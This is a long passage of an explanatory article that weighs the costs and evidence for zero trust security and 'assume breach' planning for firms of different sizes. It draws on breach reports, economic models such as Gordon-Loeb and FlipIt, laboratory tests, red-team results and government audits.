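- Among firms with 100 to 500 staff, at least one in five suffers a foothold in any given year.
- After a foothold, firms with a gateway in front of each important system lose on average half as much as similar firms without one.
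- For these firms, the saving over ten years is larger than the cost of the gateways, including staff time.

Any of the three claims could prove false. If attackers gained a foothold in only one firm in fifty, the doctrine would be wrong about how common intrusions are, even if the gateways worked well. If firms with and without gateways lost the same amount after a foothold, the remedy would be useless, though the premise might still be right. A forecast that every firm will be breached one day could not be proved false in either of these ways.

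The claim about losses is hard to check because some firms detect more of their footholds than others. Suppose two firms each suffer ten footholds, two of which turn into disasters. One firm has good monitoring and finds all ten, while the other finds only the two disasters. A researcher who counts disasters per *detected* foothold gets 20% for the first firm and 100% for the second, and concludes that monitoring prevents most disasters, though in this example it prevented none.

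Counting disasters per firm per year avoids the mistake for damage that nobody can overlook, such as wiped computers or missing salaries, but not for spies who copy files quietly. It also takes a large study. If 2% of firms have a disaster each year and gateways cut that to 1%, a one-year study needs about 2,300 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. The groups must also be alike in other ways, since firms that buy gateways may be more careful about everything else.

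A firm can accept the planning question without waiting for such a study, but it can't set a budget without some view of how often attackers get inside and how much internal defence saves when they do. Suppose gateways and the work around them cost the wholesaler $50,000 a year. To pay for themselves, they must save $50,000 per intrusion if attackers get in every year, $250,000 if they get in once in five years, and $2.5 million if they get in once in fifty years. These figures leave out any extra that the owner would pay to avoid ruin.

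## How much internal defence is worth paying for?

To set a budget, a firm needs to estimate how often attackers get in, how often they spread from there, and what that costs. The first estimate depends heavily on the firm's size.

Suppose an organisation has *n* accounts, and attackers take over each one in a given year with probability *q*, independently of the others. Each account stays safe with probability 1 − *q*, so all of them stay safe with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance that attackers take over at least one is therefore 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

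If *q* is 0.0005, an invented figure, one account in 2,000 is compromised each year on average. A manufacturer with 10,000 accounts has a 99% chance of an attacker gaining a foothold in any year, and a dental practice with 20 accounts has a 1% chance. The furniture wholesaler, with 300 accounts, has a 14% chance, or about one foothold in seven years, which is close to the invented rate of one in five years used earlier. The table shows the results if *q* is ten times lower or higher.

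| Chance that a given account falls in a year | Dental practice (20 accounts) | Wholesaler (300) | Manufacturer (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 39% |
| 0.05% | 1% | 14% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 78% | Almost 100% |

Even if the manufacturer's estimate of *q* is seven times too high, an attacker still has an even chance of gaining a foothold there each year. For a company that size, assuming a breach is close to an ordinary forecast. For the dental practice, it is a worst-case assumption in every row. Which description fits the wholesaler depends almost entirely on *q*, which the wholesaler doesn't know.

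Nobody publishes *q*, but phishing tests give some idea of how it depends on company size. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found a median click rate of 1.4% in simulated phishing emails. At that rate, an email sent to all 300 people at the wholesaler has a 99% chance of getting at least one click, compared with 25% at the dental practice. A click doesn't always give the attacker a foothold, because the browser may block the page or the system may ask for a second proof of identity.

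### What independence leaves out

Attackers often compromise several accounts together. Verizon found that at the median organisation about 6% of users reuse a password or have the same one as a colleague, so one cracked password can open several accounts. As an extreme case, suppose the manufacturer's accounts are compromised only in groups of 100, and each group has a 0.05% chance of being compromised. The chance of at least one foothold drops from 99% to 5%, although the company still loses five accounts a year on average. Grouped footholds are rarer than the formula predicts, but they do more damage when they occur.

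Attackers also get in without taking over an account. In the breaches where Verizon could tell how the attacker entered, 31% began with a software flaw and 13% with abused credentials. Another firm, such as a supplier, played a part in 48% of all breaches. The dental practice may run the same brand of remote-access device as the manufacturer, with the same flaw, so it has more than 20 ways in. Updating quickly helps less than it used to. Kutscher estimates that attackers now exploit a flaw, on average, seven days before the maker releases a fix.

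For both reasons, risk probably rises less steeply with size than the formula implies. Verizon found a median of seven leaks of login details a year at small organisations and about 20 at larger ones. If every account leaked independently at the same rate, a firm with fifty times the staff would have fifty times the leaks. Risk still rises with size, so the manufacturer needs internal defences more than the dentist does.

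### What investigators can and cannot count

The best-known figures on intrusions come from companies that sell security services. Mandiant charges for investigating breaches, and its parent, Google, sells security software. Verizon sells network and security services. In a passage on outdated modems at utilities and mining companies, Verizon suggests looking at 5G network slicing and private mobile networks, which are telecoms products. The counts may still be accurate, but the recommendations are likely to favour buying something.

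Neither company has a random sample. Mandiant's cases come from organisations that called it in. Verizon pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, which change from year to year, and it attributes part of this year's increase to collecting more data in bulk. Verizon counted 7,153 breaches at organisations with up to 1,000 staff, 466 at larger ones, and 15,006 at organisations of unknown size. Nobody can calculate one firm's yearly risk from these totals without knowing how many organisations of each size exist and how many breaches went unreported.

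Ransomware groups' own claims are less reliable. Verizon compared the victims these groups advertise with payments into their accounts. At the median group, about 9% of advertised victims seemed to have paid, compared with 31% in cases where Verizon had better information. The 9% is partly low because some victims who pay quickly are never listed. Verizon also suspected that the groups had invented a good part of their lists to look more successful.

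The data are more useful for choosing a threat model. Outsiders committed essentially all of the 1,048 breaches Verizon recorded in wholesale trade, and the motive was always money. Among utilities, 71% of breaches with a known motive involved espionage. A water company therefore needs to include foreign spies in its security budget, while a furniture wholesaler can reasonably leave them out.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) found that in 52% of the company's 2025 investigations, the organisation itself had found the first evidence of the intrusion, up from 43% the year before. Outsiders notified the organisation in 34% of cases, and the attacker did in the remaining 14%. In ransomware cases the attacker was the most common source, at 44%, because attackers have to contact the victim to demand payment. Nearly half of these organisations, which could afford to hire Mandiant, therefore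 didn't notice the intruder first, which bears on how much to spend on detection.

Late discovery also makes it harder to establish what an intruder stole. Mandiant found that intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that attackers install on devices that can't run ordinary monitoring software, lasted 393 days on average. Many companies keep their logs for only 90 days. By the time they look, the record of how the intruder entered and what they copied has gone, and the company may have to tell its customers that everything was stolen. Keeping logs longer lets the company find out what was taken instead of assuming the worst.

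Some intruders stay much longer. In February 2024 CISA, the NSA and the FBI warned about Volt Typhoon, a group working for the Chinese state that had got into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The agencies had signs that it had kept its access to some victims for at least five years. Assuming breach would have been correct for those victims throughout that time. The group used valid accounts and the administrators' own tools, and the agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis. The advisory doesn't establish how common such long intrusions are, but it shows that they can last far longer than a median of 14 days, or even 122.

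### How often a foothold spreads

Official red teams nearly always spread through the network once they are in. After the 2023 exercise described earlier, CISA published two more reports in 2024. At a federal agency, its team entered through an unpatched web server and separately by phishing. It found unprotected administrator credentials, took full control of the Windows network, and stayed unnoticed throughout the first phase. At a critical infrastructure organisation, the team got in through a web shell (a hidden page for running commands on a server) that earlier hired testers had left behind, and it also took control of the whole domain.

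Three successes don't imply that spreading is near certain, because a criminal with hundreds of footholds may drop a difficult one and try the next.

A larger set of measurements comes from mapping software, which lists who can control what on a network and traces routes from ordinary accounts to administrators' accounts. In this data, Verizon found that at 16% of organisations an attacker with a low-level account had at least an 80% chance of reaching a key administrator account or system. These figures describe open routes, which an attacker may not find or even look for. They also cover only organisations that had mapped their networks, and others may be more or less exposed.

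### If AI makes attacks cheaper

Both companies' breach data end in 2025, and AI may be making attacks easier. Mandiant concluded that AI was not the direct cause of that year's breaches, and that most still came from ordinary human and systemic failures. Verizon and the AI company Anthropic analysed records of 793 malicious users whom Anthropic had acted against between March 2025 and February 2026. The median user had asked for help with about 15 known attack techniques, and fewer than 2.5% of the techniques were rare. So AI was mostly making familiar attacks easier.

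That still makes attacks easier. Verizon thought that less skilled criminals could now carry out attacks they couldn't before. It also reported early signs in 2026 that AI was getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws, though this change was too recent to appear in its breach data.

If cheaper attacks raised *q* eightfold, an invented figure, the increase would matter most to firms at middling risk. The wholesaler's yearly chance of a foothold would rise from 14% to 70%, and the dental practice's from 1% to 8%. The manufacturer's chance could hardly rise, but it would expect 40 footholds a year instead of five.

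Verizon concluded that companies should get the basics right instead of reinventing their defences, since AI mostly speeds up techniques that defenders already know. If so, the wholesaler should probably pay for updates and second proofs of identity before it pays for gateways inside the network.

### The expected saving

Suppose the manufacturer would lose $40 million if an attacker spread from a foothold to its main systems. Suppose also that this happens in 5% of the years in which it has a foothold, and that segmentation cuts the 5% to 2%. The company saves 0.993 × (0.05 − 0.02) × $40 million, or about $1.2 million a year. With the same percentages and $400,000 at stake, the dental practice saves 0.00995 × 0.03 × $400,000, or about $120 a year, which might not pay for one hour of a network engineer's time.

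The manufacturer's figure depends on what the 5% refers to. The company expects five footholds a year. If *each* has a 5% chance of spreading, the company suffers a disaster about every four years. Segmentation would reduce that to one every ten years, saving 0.15 × $40 million, or $6 million a year. The dental practice's $120 doesn't change, because the practice almost never has two footholds in one year.

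The 5% may be far too low for a badly organised network. The next table adds the wholesaler, with an invented $4 million at stake, and a second case in which segmentation cuts the chance of spreading from 80% to 20%. It still uses the simpler assumption of at most one disaster a year.

| | Dental practice | Wholesaler | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a foothold in a year | 1% | 14% | 99% |
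| Loss if the attacker spreads | $400,000 | $4 million | $40 million |
| Yearly saving, 5% cut to 2% | $120 | $17,000 | $1.2 million |
| Yearly saving, 80% cut to 20% | $2,400 | $334,000 | $24 million |

In the earlier example, the gateways and the work around them would cost the wholesaler $50,000 a year. That would be a waste of money in the third row but a bargain in the fourth. The wholesaler was originally nearer the fourth row, because any machine could connect to any other and one technician's account gave access to every PC. It can find out which row it is in by hiring a tester or mapping its own network for a few weeks, but it will never know its *q* nearly as well.

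The loss is also hard to estimate. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* puts the average at $6 million worldwide and $11.5 million for American companies, but a few enormous cases can pull up such an average. Verizon cites an estimated £300 million loss from the April 2025 ransomware attack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer, which disrupted online sales and stock ordering for weeks. Verizon also reports that 69% of victims paid no ransom and that the median payment among the rest was $139,875, though a ransom is only part of what an attack costs. Even at the worldwide average, segmentation would save the wholesaler only about $25,000 a year in the milder case. An owner who feared bankruptcy could still reasonably pay more than that.

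### A ceiling on spending

A firm can spend too much on a security measure even if the measure saves more than it costs. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) asked how much a firm should spend when each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. For two broad families of curves that relate spending to risk in this way, they proved that the best amount is never more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the loss the firm would expect without the spending.

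One of their families is easy to work through. Let *L* be the expected yearly loss, and suppose that spending *z* dollars multiplies it by exp(−*rz*), so that every dollar removes the same fraction of whatever risk remains. The firm's total cost is what it still expects to lose plus what it spends:

*L* × exp(−*rz*) + *z*

The firm should stop when the next dollar saves exactly one dollar, which happens at *z* = ln(*rL*)/*r*. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(*u*)/*u*, where *u* = *rL*. That share reaches its maximum of 1/*e* when *u* = *e*, about 2.718. If *u* is 1 or less, even the first dollar saves no more than a dollar, and the firm should spend nothing.

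The manufacturer's expected loss is 0.993 × 0.05 × $40 million, about $2 million a year, so its ceiling is about $730,000. Suppose that segmenting the whole network costs $1 million a year and cuts the expected loss by 60%, to about $800,000. The total is then about $1.8 million, $190,000 less than the cost of doing nothing. But if the company can do the work in stages along such a curve, it should segment only the most important systems and stop at about $650,000, which would save $240,000 compared with doing nothing. The dental practice's expected loss is $200 a year, so its ceiling is $73.

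The 37% ceiling assumes that the buyer can stop partway through a project. If a supplier offers the whole segmentation project or none of it, the manufacturer should pay the $1 million, which is half its expected loss. Willemson (2006) showed that the ceiling can also fail for smooth curves. One curve that satisfies Gordon and Loeb's general conditions justifies spending up to half the expected loss, and under slightly looser conditions the justified share can approach 100%.

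Gordon and Loeb also assumed a single period and a firm that cares only about average results, and they excluded catastrophic losses and national defence. A defence ministry therefore can't use the 37% figure to cap its budget, but a wholesaler can use it as a warning when a salesman presents the whole expected loss as the amount worth spending.

### Paying to evict an intruder nobody can see

Unlike Gordon and Loeb's model, the game FlipIt has attackers who react to the defence. In it, an attacker and a defender secretly take control of the same machine from each other. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) gives the full analysis.

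Suppose control of the machine is worth one unit a day. A reset, such as wiping the machine and changing its passwords, costs the defender 3 units, and an attack costs the attacker 30 units. The defender resets every *d* days and the attacker attacks every *a* days, each starting at a random moment.

If attacks are no more frequent than resets, the chance of an attack between two resets is *d*/*a*. When one comes, it is equally likely at any point in the interval, so on average the attacker keeps control for half of it. The attacker therefore holds the machine for a fraction *d*/(2*a*) of the time. Per day, the two sides get:

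- Defender: 1 − *d*/(2*a*) − 3/*d*
- Attacker: *d*/(2*a*) − 30/*a*, which equals (*d*/2 − 30)/*a*

Whether the attacker makes a profit depends only on *d*, the number of days between resets. If *d* is more than 60, an attack brings more than 30 days of control on average and costs the equivalent of 30, so the attacker should attack more often. If *d* is less than 60, every attack loses value, so the attacker should not attack. At exactly 60 days, the attacker breaks even at any rate slower than one attack per reset and loses at faster rates.

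The defender has to balance lost control against the cost of resets. The defender does best when *d*² = 6*a*, so if attacks come every 600 days, the defender should reset every 60. Neither side can then gain by changing its own schedule, so this is the equilibrium. The formula that van Dijk and colleagues proved for the general case gives the same numbers. The attacker holds the machine 5% of the time, which exactly covers the cost of the attacks. Resets use up another 5% of the machine's value, and the defender keeps 90%.

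Assuming the worst does not have to lead to unlimited spending. In FlipIt, every attack succeeds completely and without the defender noticing, yet the defender spends 5% of the machine's value and accepts that an intruder will sometimes be on it.

The defender can do slightly better by convincing the attacker that resets will come every 59 days whatever happens. A rational attacker would then give up because attacks would lose value, and the defender would keep about 95%. Van Dijk and colleagues advise defenders to move fast for this reason. But once the attacks stop, the resets look like a waste, and a manager who cuts them makes attacking profitable again.

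Cheap attacks change the result a great deal. In the next table the reset still costs 3.

| Cost of an attack | Days between resets | Days between attacks | Time under the attacker's control | Value the defender keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 600 | 5% | 90% |
| 10 | 20 | 67 | 15% | 70% |
| 6 | 12 | 24 | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 18 | 6 | 83% | 0% |

As the cost of an attack falls, the defender has to reset more often and is left with less. Once an attack costs no more than a reset, the cost of resetting equals the value of the defender's share of control. If the cost of an attack falls further, the defender resets less often, because each reset gives so little time in control.

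Attacks may already be cheap. Verizon found that criminals who sell ready-made access to companies typically ask about $700 for an ordinary account and $1,300 for an administrator's. If a day's control of the wholesaler's network is worth $100 to a thief, the ordinary account costs as much as seven days' control is worth, and the defender in this game would keep 57%. The thief has other expenses, but AI tools are reducing some of them.

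As long as a reset costs less than an attack, the share the defender keeps depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If the cost of an attack falls from 30 to 3 and the cost of a reset falls from 3 to 0.3, the defender still keeps 90% by resetting every six days. Money spent on making resets cheaper can therefore be worth more than money spent on another barrier to intruders. *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy* (Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues) gives the example of virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. A virtual machine can be restored from a clean copy in a couple of minutes, while a physical machine needs a full wipe and reinstallation. The paper also suggests raising the cost of an attack, for instance by splitting a key across several servers so that a thief has to break into all of them.

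The cost of a reset includes the time staff spend on it, which comes to 50 hours if changing passwords takes each of the wholesaler's 300 staff ten minutes. Regular resets also suit passwords poorly, because a thief can tell that a password has changed by trying it. Against a thief who learns the schedule, Bowers and colleagues recommend random timing, or resets so frequent that even a perfectly timed attack isn't worth its cost. In this example, the frequent resets must be less than 30 days apart, which costs the defender a little over 10% of the machine's value.

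Resets do nothing to stop a dishonest insider. *BG-FlipIn* (Jiao, Chen and Hong, 2025) adds an insider who takes a share of whatever the defender controls and whose motives the defender doesn't know. If that share is fixed at 20% and the insider isn't working with the attacker, then under the paper's payoffs the defender still resets every 60 days, but attacks now come every 480 days and the defender keeps 70% instead of 90%. The defender gains less from each reset because the insider takes part of what it recovers.

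FlipIt fits spies better than thieves, because its attacker gains from every day of control. Van Dijk and colleagues offer it as a model of attackers who want to stay, not those with a single task. A thief can change 40 bank account numbers in a few minutes. Thieves are also common, and Verizon found ransomware in 48% of breaches. Criminals now hand over access faster too. Kutscher reports that the median time between one group's break-in and a second group's getting access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It fell because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. The second group may still wait days before using them, but the wholesaler can't count on that. A monthly reset will usually come too late to stop such thieves, so the wholesaler has to rely on whatever stands between Ines's laptop and the payroll database when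 the attack begins.

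## What has zero trust achieved, and at what cost?

A barrier between Ines's laptop and the payroll database pays for itself only if it stops enough intruders. The savings calculated so far used invented figures for how many it stops. Most published evidence is about whether the controls work as designed or whether organisations have installed them, and much less is about losses.

### In the laboratory

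An ordinary firewall that lets an administrator's PC reach the payroll server lets every program on that PC reach it, including any that an attacker has planted. *Breaking Ambient Trust* (Bajaber, Ji and Gao, 2026) describes a system called NetZone that closes this gap. When someone signs in, NetZone gives each program they run a small tag listing the machines that person may reach. The tag travels with the person's network traffic. If they connect to a second computer and start a program there, the program carries their tag, not that of the computer's usual owner. Network switches read the tag at the start of each connection and drop any connection that the tag doesn't allow.

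The main test used three virtual machines: one belonging to Bob, a malicious ordinary user; one belonging to Alice, an administrator; and a server that only Alice was allowed to reach. In seven attacks, including self-spreading malware and data theft through Gmail, Bob broke into Alice's machine and used it to attack the server. All seven got data out of the server when it had only a traditional firewall, but none did with NetZone, which let legitimate traffic keep 99.9% of its speed. On three larger networks, including a simulation of Stanford University's backbone, firewalls blocked 3 to 5% of the attacker's routes to the target, while NetZone blocked all of them.

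This is a proper comparison, since the same attacks ran under both conditions. But university researchers were testing their own system against a firewall that filters traffic only by address and port, so the seven attacks don't show that NetZone stops more than a commercial zero trust product would. The 100% is also less surprising than it sounds, because the rules allowed only administrators to reach the target. Bajaber and colleagues assume that the rules are right and that nobody has tampered with the switches or the tagging software, and under those assumptions the result shows that NetZone enforces its rules.

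They also exclude stolen credentials. At the wholesaler, the attacker's program started from Ines's email, so it would presumably carry Ines's tag, which doesn't give access to payroll. If the attacker managed to complete a new sign-in as the technician, NetZone would issue the technician's tag.

Tyagi and Murugesan (2025), in *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation*, offer a way to compare access rules without attacking anything. They work at ColorTokens, which sells network segmentation. Their method gives every connection a probability that an intruder can use it to take over the next machine. Remote-control connections get a high figure and database connections a low one. If an intruder could reach machine *j* by way of several machines *m*, the chance that at least one route works is

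1 − ∏ (1 − *P*(*i* to *m*) × *W*(*m* to *j*))

where *P* is the chance of having got as far as *m* and *W* is the probability for the last connection. Repeating the calculation adds one more step each time. The first step always counts as certain.

Their small example has a web server, an application server and a database. The web server can reach the application server, which can reach the database with probability 0.3 and go back to the web server with probability 0.9. Within two steps, an intruder on the web server has a 30% chance of reaching the database. An intruder on the application server reaches both other machines, and one on the database reaches neither. The network's score is the average over all six pairs, 0.55.

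A firm can delete a connection and see how far the score falls. Tyagi and Murugesan advise cutting remote-control connections first because they report that this lowers the score most. But in their own example, cutting the 0.3 link to the database lowers the score further (to 0.33) than cutting the 0.9 link does (to 0.38). This happens because they assume the first step always succeeds, so a weak direct link counts as much as a strong one. In another example they multiply 0.1 by 0.2 and put the chance of reaching a database through a web server at about 2%, although their rule about the first step makes it 20%.

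The probabilities are judgements, not measurements of real attacks. The paper's abstract mentions anonymised snapshots of company networks, but the body presents only two invented networks and one real one, which Tyagi and Murugesan call a qualitative example. The score may help a firm rank two plans for the same network, but nobody has used it to show that firms with lower scores lose less.

NIST ran the largest laboratory project and published the final version of its implementation guide in June 2025. Working with 24 technology companies that contributed products, it built 19 example architectures and ran the same kinds of access request through them. It also used a Mandiant tool that imitates attacks to check whether the controls responded. The project is good evidence that a company can assemble a working zero trust architecture from products on sale, but not that doing so reduces breaches,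 because it wasn't designed to compare the builds with conventional networks under real attack.

The problems the project reported may be more useful than its successes. Many of the products didn't work together without custom programming. In one build, the device-management tool could alert the discovery tool to a problem with a laptop, but the discovery tool couldn't send its own warnings back. The two earliest builds NIST describes in detail checked the user's device but not the machine that held the data. Later builds often had several policy engines, each with its own rules, so one engine might have evidence that a laptop was unsafe while another had evidence that its user was behaving oddly. In the design by Rose and colleagues, a single decision draws on all of that information.

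### In the field

Google's BeyondCorp articles, the best-known account of a large company doing without a trusted office network, show that this can be done at great scale. In 2018, Google reported the most striking result, that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring physical security keys in early 2017. This is Google's own before-and-after comparison for one control, and the company now sells access products that grew out of BeyondCorp. Security keys would also work on a network with a traditional perimeter.

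Red teams give a more direct test because they start from the same premise as assume breach. On instructions from Congress, the Pentagon's office of operational test and evaluation, DOT&E, attacks military networks during exercises. DOT&E has no product to sell, though it had recommended moving away from perimeter defence for years. In its *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* review for fiscal 2022, which covered 49 assessments, its red teams routinely got through network perimeters. But at two or more military commands, they could not break in or move around even when given access. This is about the closest published evidence comes to showing that a network can contain an intruder.

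DOT&E credited those commands with hardening their headquarters networks, though that work may not have involved zero trust. It also called trained defenders the most critical factor in surviving an attack. A command with good defenders probably has better access rules too, and the published summary doesn't separate the two effects. A year later, DOT&E reported that perimeter defences at most commands were effective but that red teams were "generally successful" once inside. It had seen positive results where commands adopted some zero trust principles, but had not yet seen a complete implementation. The detailed reports are classified.

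Flank Speed, the Navy's cloud service for email, files and other office work, has the most impressive score. It has more than 560,000 users. PEO Digital, the Navy office responsible for it, reported that in spring 2024, three years before the deadline, it passed all 91 of the Pentagon's target zero trust activities and 60 of the 61 advanced ones. The testers worked as a purple team, with attackers and defenders cooperating. The Pentagon's zero trust office, whose job is to promote the programme, sponsored the test, and Microsoft, whose cloud Flank Speed runs on, took part. There was no comparison network. The head of the zero trust office said the result demonstrated that zero trust defences work "very effectively". The result shows that the Navy carried out nearly everything on the Pentagon's list and that the controls held up in a month of testing, but not whether the list was the right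 one.

A customer's test may also exclude the vendor's equipment. DOT&E complained in 2022 that contracts with commercial cloud companies didn't let the Pentagon independently assess the underlying infrastructure. The signing key stolen in the 2023 intrusion at Microsoft belonged to that layer. By the following year, the Pentagon's main cloud contracts required such assessments, and DOT&E was urging the department to carry them out.

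### What counts as having it

In a 2023 survey by the technology company Unisys, cited in Aiello's doctoral dissertation *Prescriptive Zero Trust* (2024), 43% of professionals said their companies had zero trust solutions in place and 46% said theirs were moving towards them. Inspectors who examine the actual systems find less adoption than these figures suggest.

*The IRS Has Made Limited Progress Implementing Zero Trust Data Principles* (2026), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), found that the US tax agency had moved 41 of its 187 data stores into its new inventory between April 2022 and October 2025. At that pace, it would finish around 2038. The agency encrypted 149 critical systems by the end of 2023, but stopped work on the remaining 126 in June 2025 because Treasury priorities changed. In November it said it planned to resume. The servers that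 hold the encryption keys are in restricted rooms, and the access cards are locked in cabinets. Staff had not changed the combinations on schedule, and TIGTA's auditors entered restricted areas at two sites without signing the log.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission, a small regulator, was also still near the start 19 months after the federal deadline. In the CPSC Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the CPSC’s Zero Trust Implementation* (2026), an outside accounting firm placed the agency in the lowest two of CISA's four stages. The firm recorded no formal findings because the agency was on the planned path. GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) found that 4 of 24 Pentagon business computing programmes had no plan to meet the 2027 deadline.

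| Source | Period | Result | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys, cited by Aiello | 2023 | 43% | Respondents said that their company had zero trust products or services in place |
| PEO Digital | 2024 | 151 of 152 | Activities that testers confirmed in one cloud service |
| GAO | 2025 | 4 of 24 without a plan | A written plan for the 2027 deadline |
| TIGTA | 2025–26 | 3 of 8 | Data functions above the lowest stage, by the IRS's own rating; auditors checked five of the eight |
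| CPSC Office of Inspector General | 2026 | Lowest two stages | Stage reached on CISA's scale, as confirmed by auditors |

These results can't be compared with one another, because a firm that has bought one product and a navy that has finished 151 activities both count as adopters. The inspectors are the most independent sources here, since they sell nothing and their audits often embarrass the agency, but they count controls rather than measure results. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Compliance* (2025) is even further from measuring results, since its objective was to determine whether the department had written the strategy, architecture and plans that Congress required. An agency could pass every such audit and still suffer a serious breach the same year.

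### What insurers can see

Unlike inspectors, insurers and brokers know both what each customer said about its controls and which customers later made a claim. In 2023 Marsh McLennan, a large insurance broker, compared its North American clients' questionnaires with their claims. Firms that had hardened their systems, for example by replacing risky default settings, were nearly six times less likely to have an incident than firms that hadn't. Firms that required a second proof of identity everywhere it matters were only 1.4 times less likely to have one than firms that didn't.

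This study at least has a comparison group and counts real incidents. But it compares firms that chose to harden their systems with firms that didn't, and the first group was probably more careful about everything else. Better default settings alone are unlikely to cut incidents sixfold. Customers also fill in the questionnaires themselves, and their answers can affect their premiums. The study rated individual controls, several of them older than zero trust, so it doesn't show whether the wholesaler would gain anything from a gateway in front of each system once its laptops are in good order.

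Aiello noted a "substantial gap in the understanding of its effectiveness", and the dissertation tries to narrow that gap with a questionnaire. But respondents can report only the intrusions they noticed.

### Money and years

The costs are easier to find, though seldom complete. NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NASA's Zero Trust Architecture* (2025) reports a budget of about $211 million for fiscal years 2024 to 2029, or roughly $35 million a year. That covers only corporate systems, such as email and time cards. Mission systems and those of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory must be funded from their own budgets, at an unknown cost. NASA's mission branches and research centres own nearly half its computers and servers, and work on the mission systems had not begun at the time of the audit. Congress gave the agency no extra money for any of this.

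Some of the systems may never fit zero trust. NASA still communicates with the spacecraft Voyager 1, which was launched in 1977 and is now more than 15 billion miles away. The inspectors thought modern security techniques were probably too risky for it because a mistake could end the mission.

NIST answers that zero trust is a set of principles that organisations of any size can adopt in steps, starting with what they already own. It lists the belief that only large organisations can afford zero trust as an obstacle to adoption. NIST's answer is fair for least privilege, which the wholesaler can begin by removing the technician's rights on most PCs. It is less convincing for the full architecture. NIST's own first build combined products from ten companies, although a project meant to demonstrate many vendors' products will use more of them than a buyer needs. Building from scratch also makes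 adoption much easier. The Navy built Flank Speed that way in 2021, when its staff were working from home because of the pandemic, and so avoided most of the work that is delaying the IRS.

### Prompts and the habit of approving them

Suppose the wholesaler's new system requires each of the 300 staff to give a second proof of identity five times a day, and each request takes 15 seconds. Over 230 working days, that comes to about 1,440 hours. At $40 an hour, this time costs $57,500 a year, which is more than the $50,000 assumed earlier for the gateways and doesn't appear in the security budget.

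The prompts also become less effective as people get used to them. NASA's Office of Inspector General warns that users tire of signing in repeatedly and look for workarounds, which bring new risks. Worse, some users approve requests without reading them. In 2022 an attacker who had an Uber contractor's password kept trying to sign in, and each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor's phone. The contractor refused several and finally accepted one. If a tired employee approves one unexpected request in a hundred, an attacker who sends fifty has a 39% chance of getting in.

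*15 Years of Zero Trust* (2025), from ISC2, an association that certifies security professionals, replies that cyberattacks are in the news so often that people now prefer a few prompts a day to losing their jobs after an attack. It gives no data, and people can accept prompts without reading them. A stronger reply is that the prompts are a poor design, and zero trust doesn't need them. The federal strategy calls for sign-in methods that resist phishing, such as smartcards or security keys, which an attacker elsewhere can't trigger on someone's phone. A single sign-on each morning, followed by silent checks of the laptop, would cut the wholesaler's bill to about $11,500, though NASA's inspectors caution that single sign-on isn't feasible for every system.

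### Watching the staff

Silent checks save employees time but reduce their privacy. Kindervag wanted all traffic logged, partly so that staff would know someone was watching. The contextual algorithm that detects when Ines opens 100 customer records also logs what she opened on every other day, when she started work and how long she was away from her desk. She may have agreed to this only for security, or never been asked, but a manager could also use the log to judge her performance.

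The case for logging rests on incidents like the State Department's in 2023, when only a mailbox log revealed the intruders. The wholesaler can intrude less on its employees by logging access to payroll and the customer list in detail and ordinary browsing hardly at all, and by letting only investigators see names. Deciding how long to keep the records is harder. Companies that delete them after 90 days often can't work out what a patient spy took, but keeping them for two years creates a long record of employees' movements that an attacker may also steal.

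### Dependence on a few suppliers

When every request needs the policy engine's approval, a failure of the sign-in service stops the whole firm. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and if those hours fall during the working day, nobody at the wholesaler can open payroll, stock or email. On the old network, people who were already inside could usually keep working.

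Integration problems like those NIST had push buyers towards fewer suppliers, because products from one company tend to work together. One of NIST's later builds runs almost entirely on Microsoft products. The military is also moving in this direction. In GovCIO Media & Research's *How the Navy is Scaling Zero Trust With Flank Speed*, Navy official Scott St. Pierre says that cloud environments "bring a measure of zero trust with them", which lets the Navy adopt what the providers have built. The Navy gets its architecture quickly this way, but it also inherits any mistakes its provider made.

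The wholesaler's alternative is to run its own sign-in server, which one part-time administrator would have to patch and defend. Most small firms would do that worse than a large supplier. They can reduce their dependence on the supplier by keeping a few emergency accounts that work without it, with the credentials stored in a safe and tested twice a year, though each account adds credentials that somebody could steal.

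### Products sold under the name

NASA's inspectors quote a 2021 warning from an analyst at Forrester, Kindervag's former employer: "Attempting to buy Zero Trust as a product sets organizations up for failure." The usual defence of selling such products is that customers need them because they don't build their own policy engines, and that a bad purchase is the buyer's mistake.

NIST's guidance is partly to blame for how loosely sellers use the term "zero trust". NIST describes zero trust architecture as a set of concepts and principles, not technical specifications that anyone can comply with, and it declines to certify products. This flexibility suits agencies as different as NASA and the product safety regulator, but it also lets any seller call a product zero trust without being wrong. A buyer can protect itself by requiring a specific result in the contract, such as passing the ten-day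 test from Ines's laptop.

### A study that could measure losses

Firms that buy internal defences differ from firms that don't, so a convincing study would have to assign the defences at random. An insurer or a government could recruit 1,000 firms with 100 to 500 staff that all want gateways, and pay for 500 of them, chosen at random, to install them at once. The other 500 would wait five years. If 2% of firms a year normally have a disaster and gateways halve that rate, about 475 firms in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference over five years. At $50,000 per firm per year, the gateways would cost $125 million, well under what NASA plans to spend on its corporate systems alone.

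The study should count only disasters that nobody can overlook. Comparing average losses in dollars would take many more firms, because one enormous loss can dominate the average. The study should also record the hours that staff lose to prompts and refused requests. Firms that never finish installing their gateways must still be counted in the group that received them, because unfinished migrations are a normal part of zero trust, as the IRS has found.

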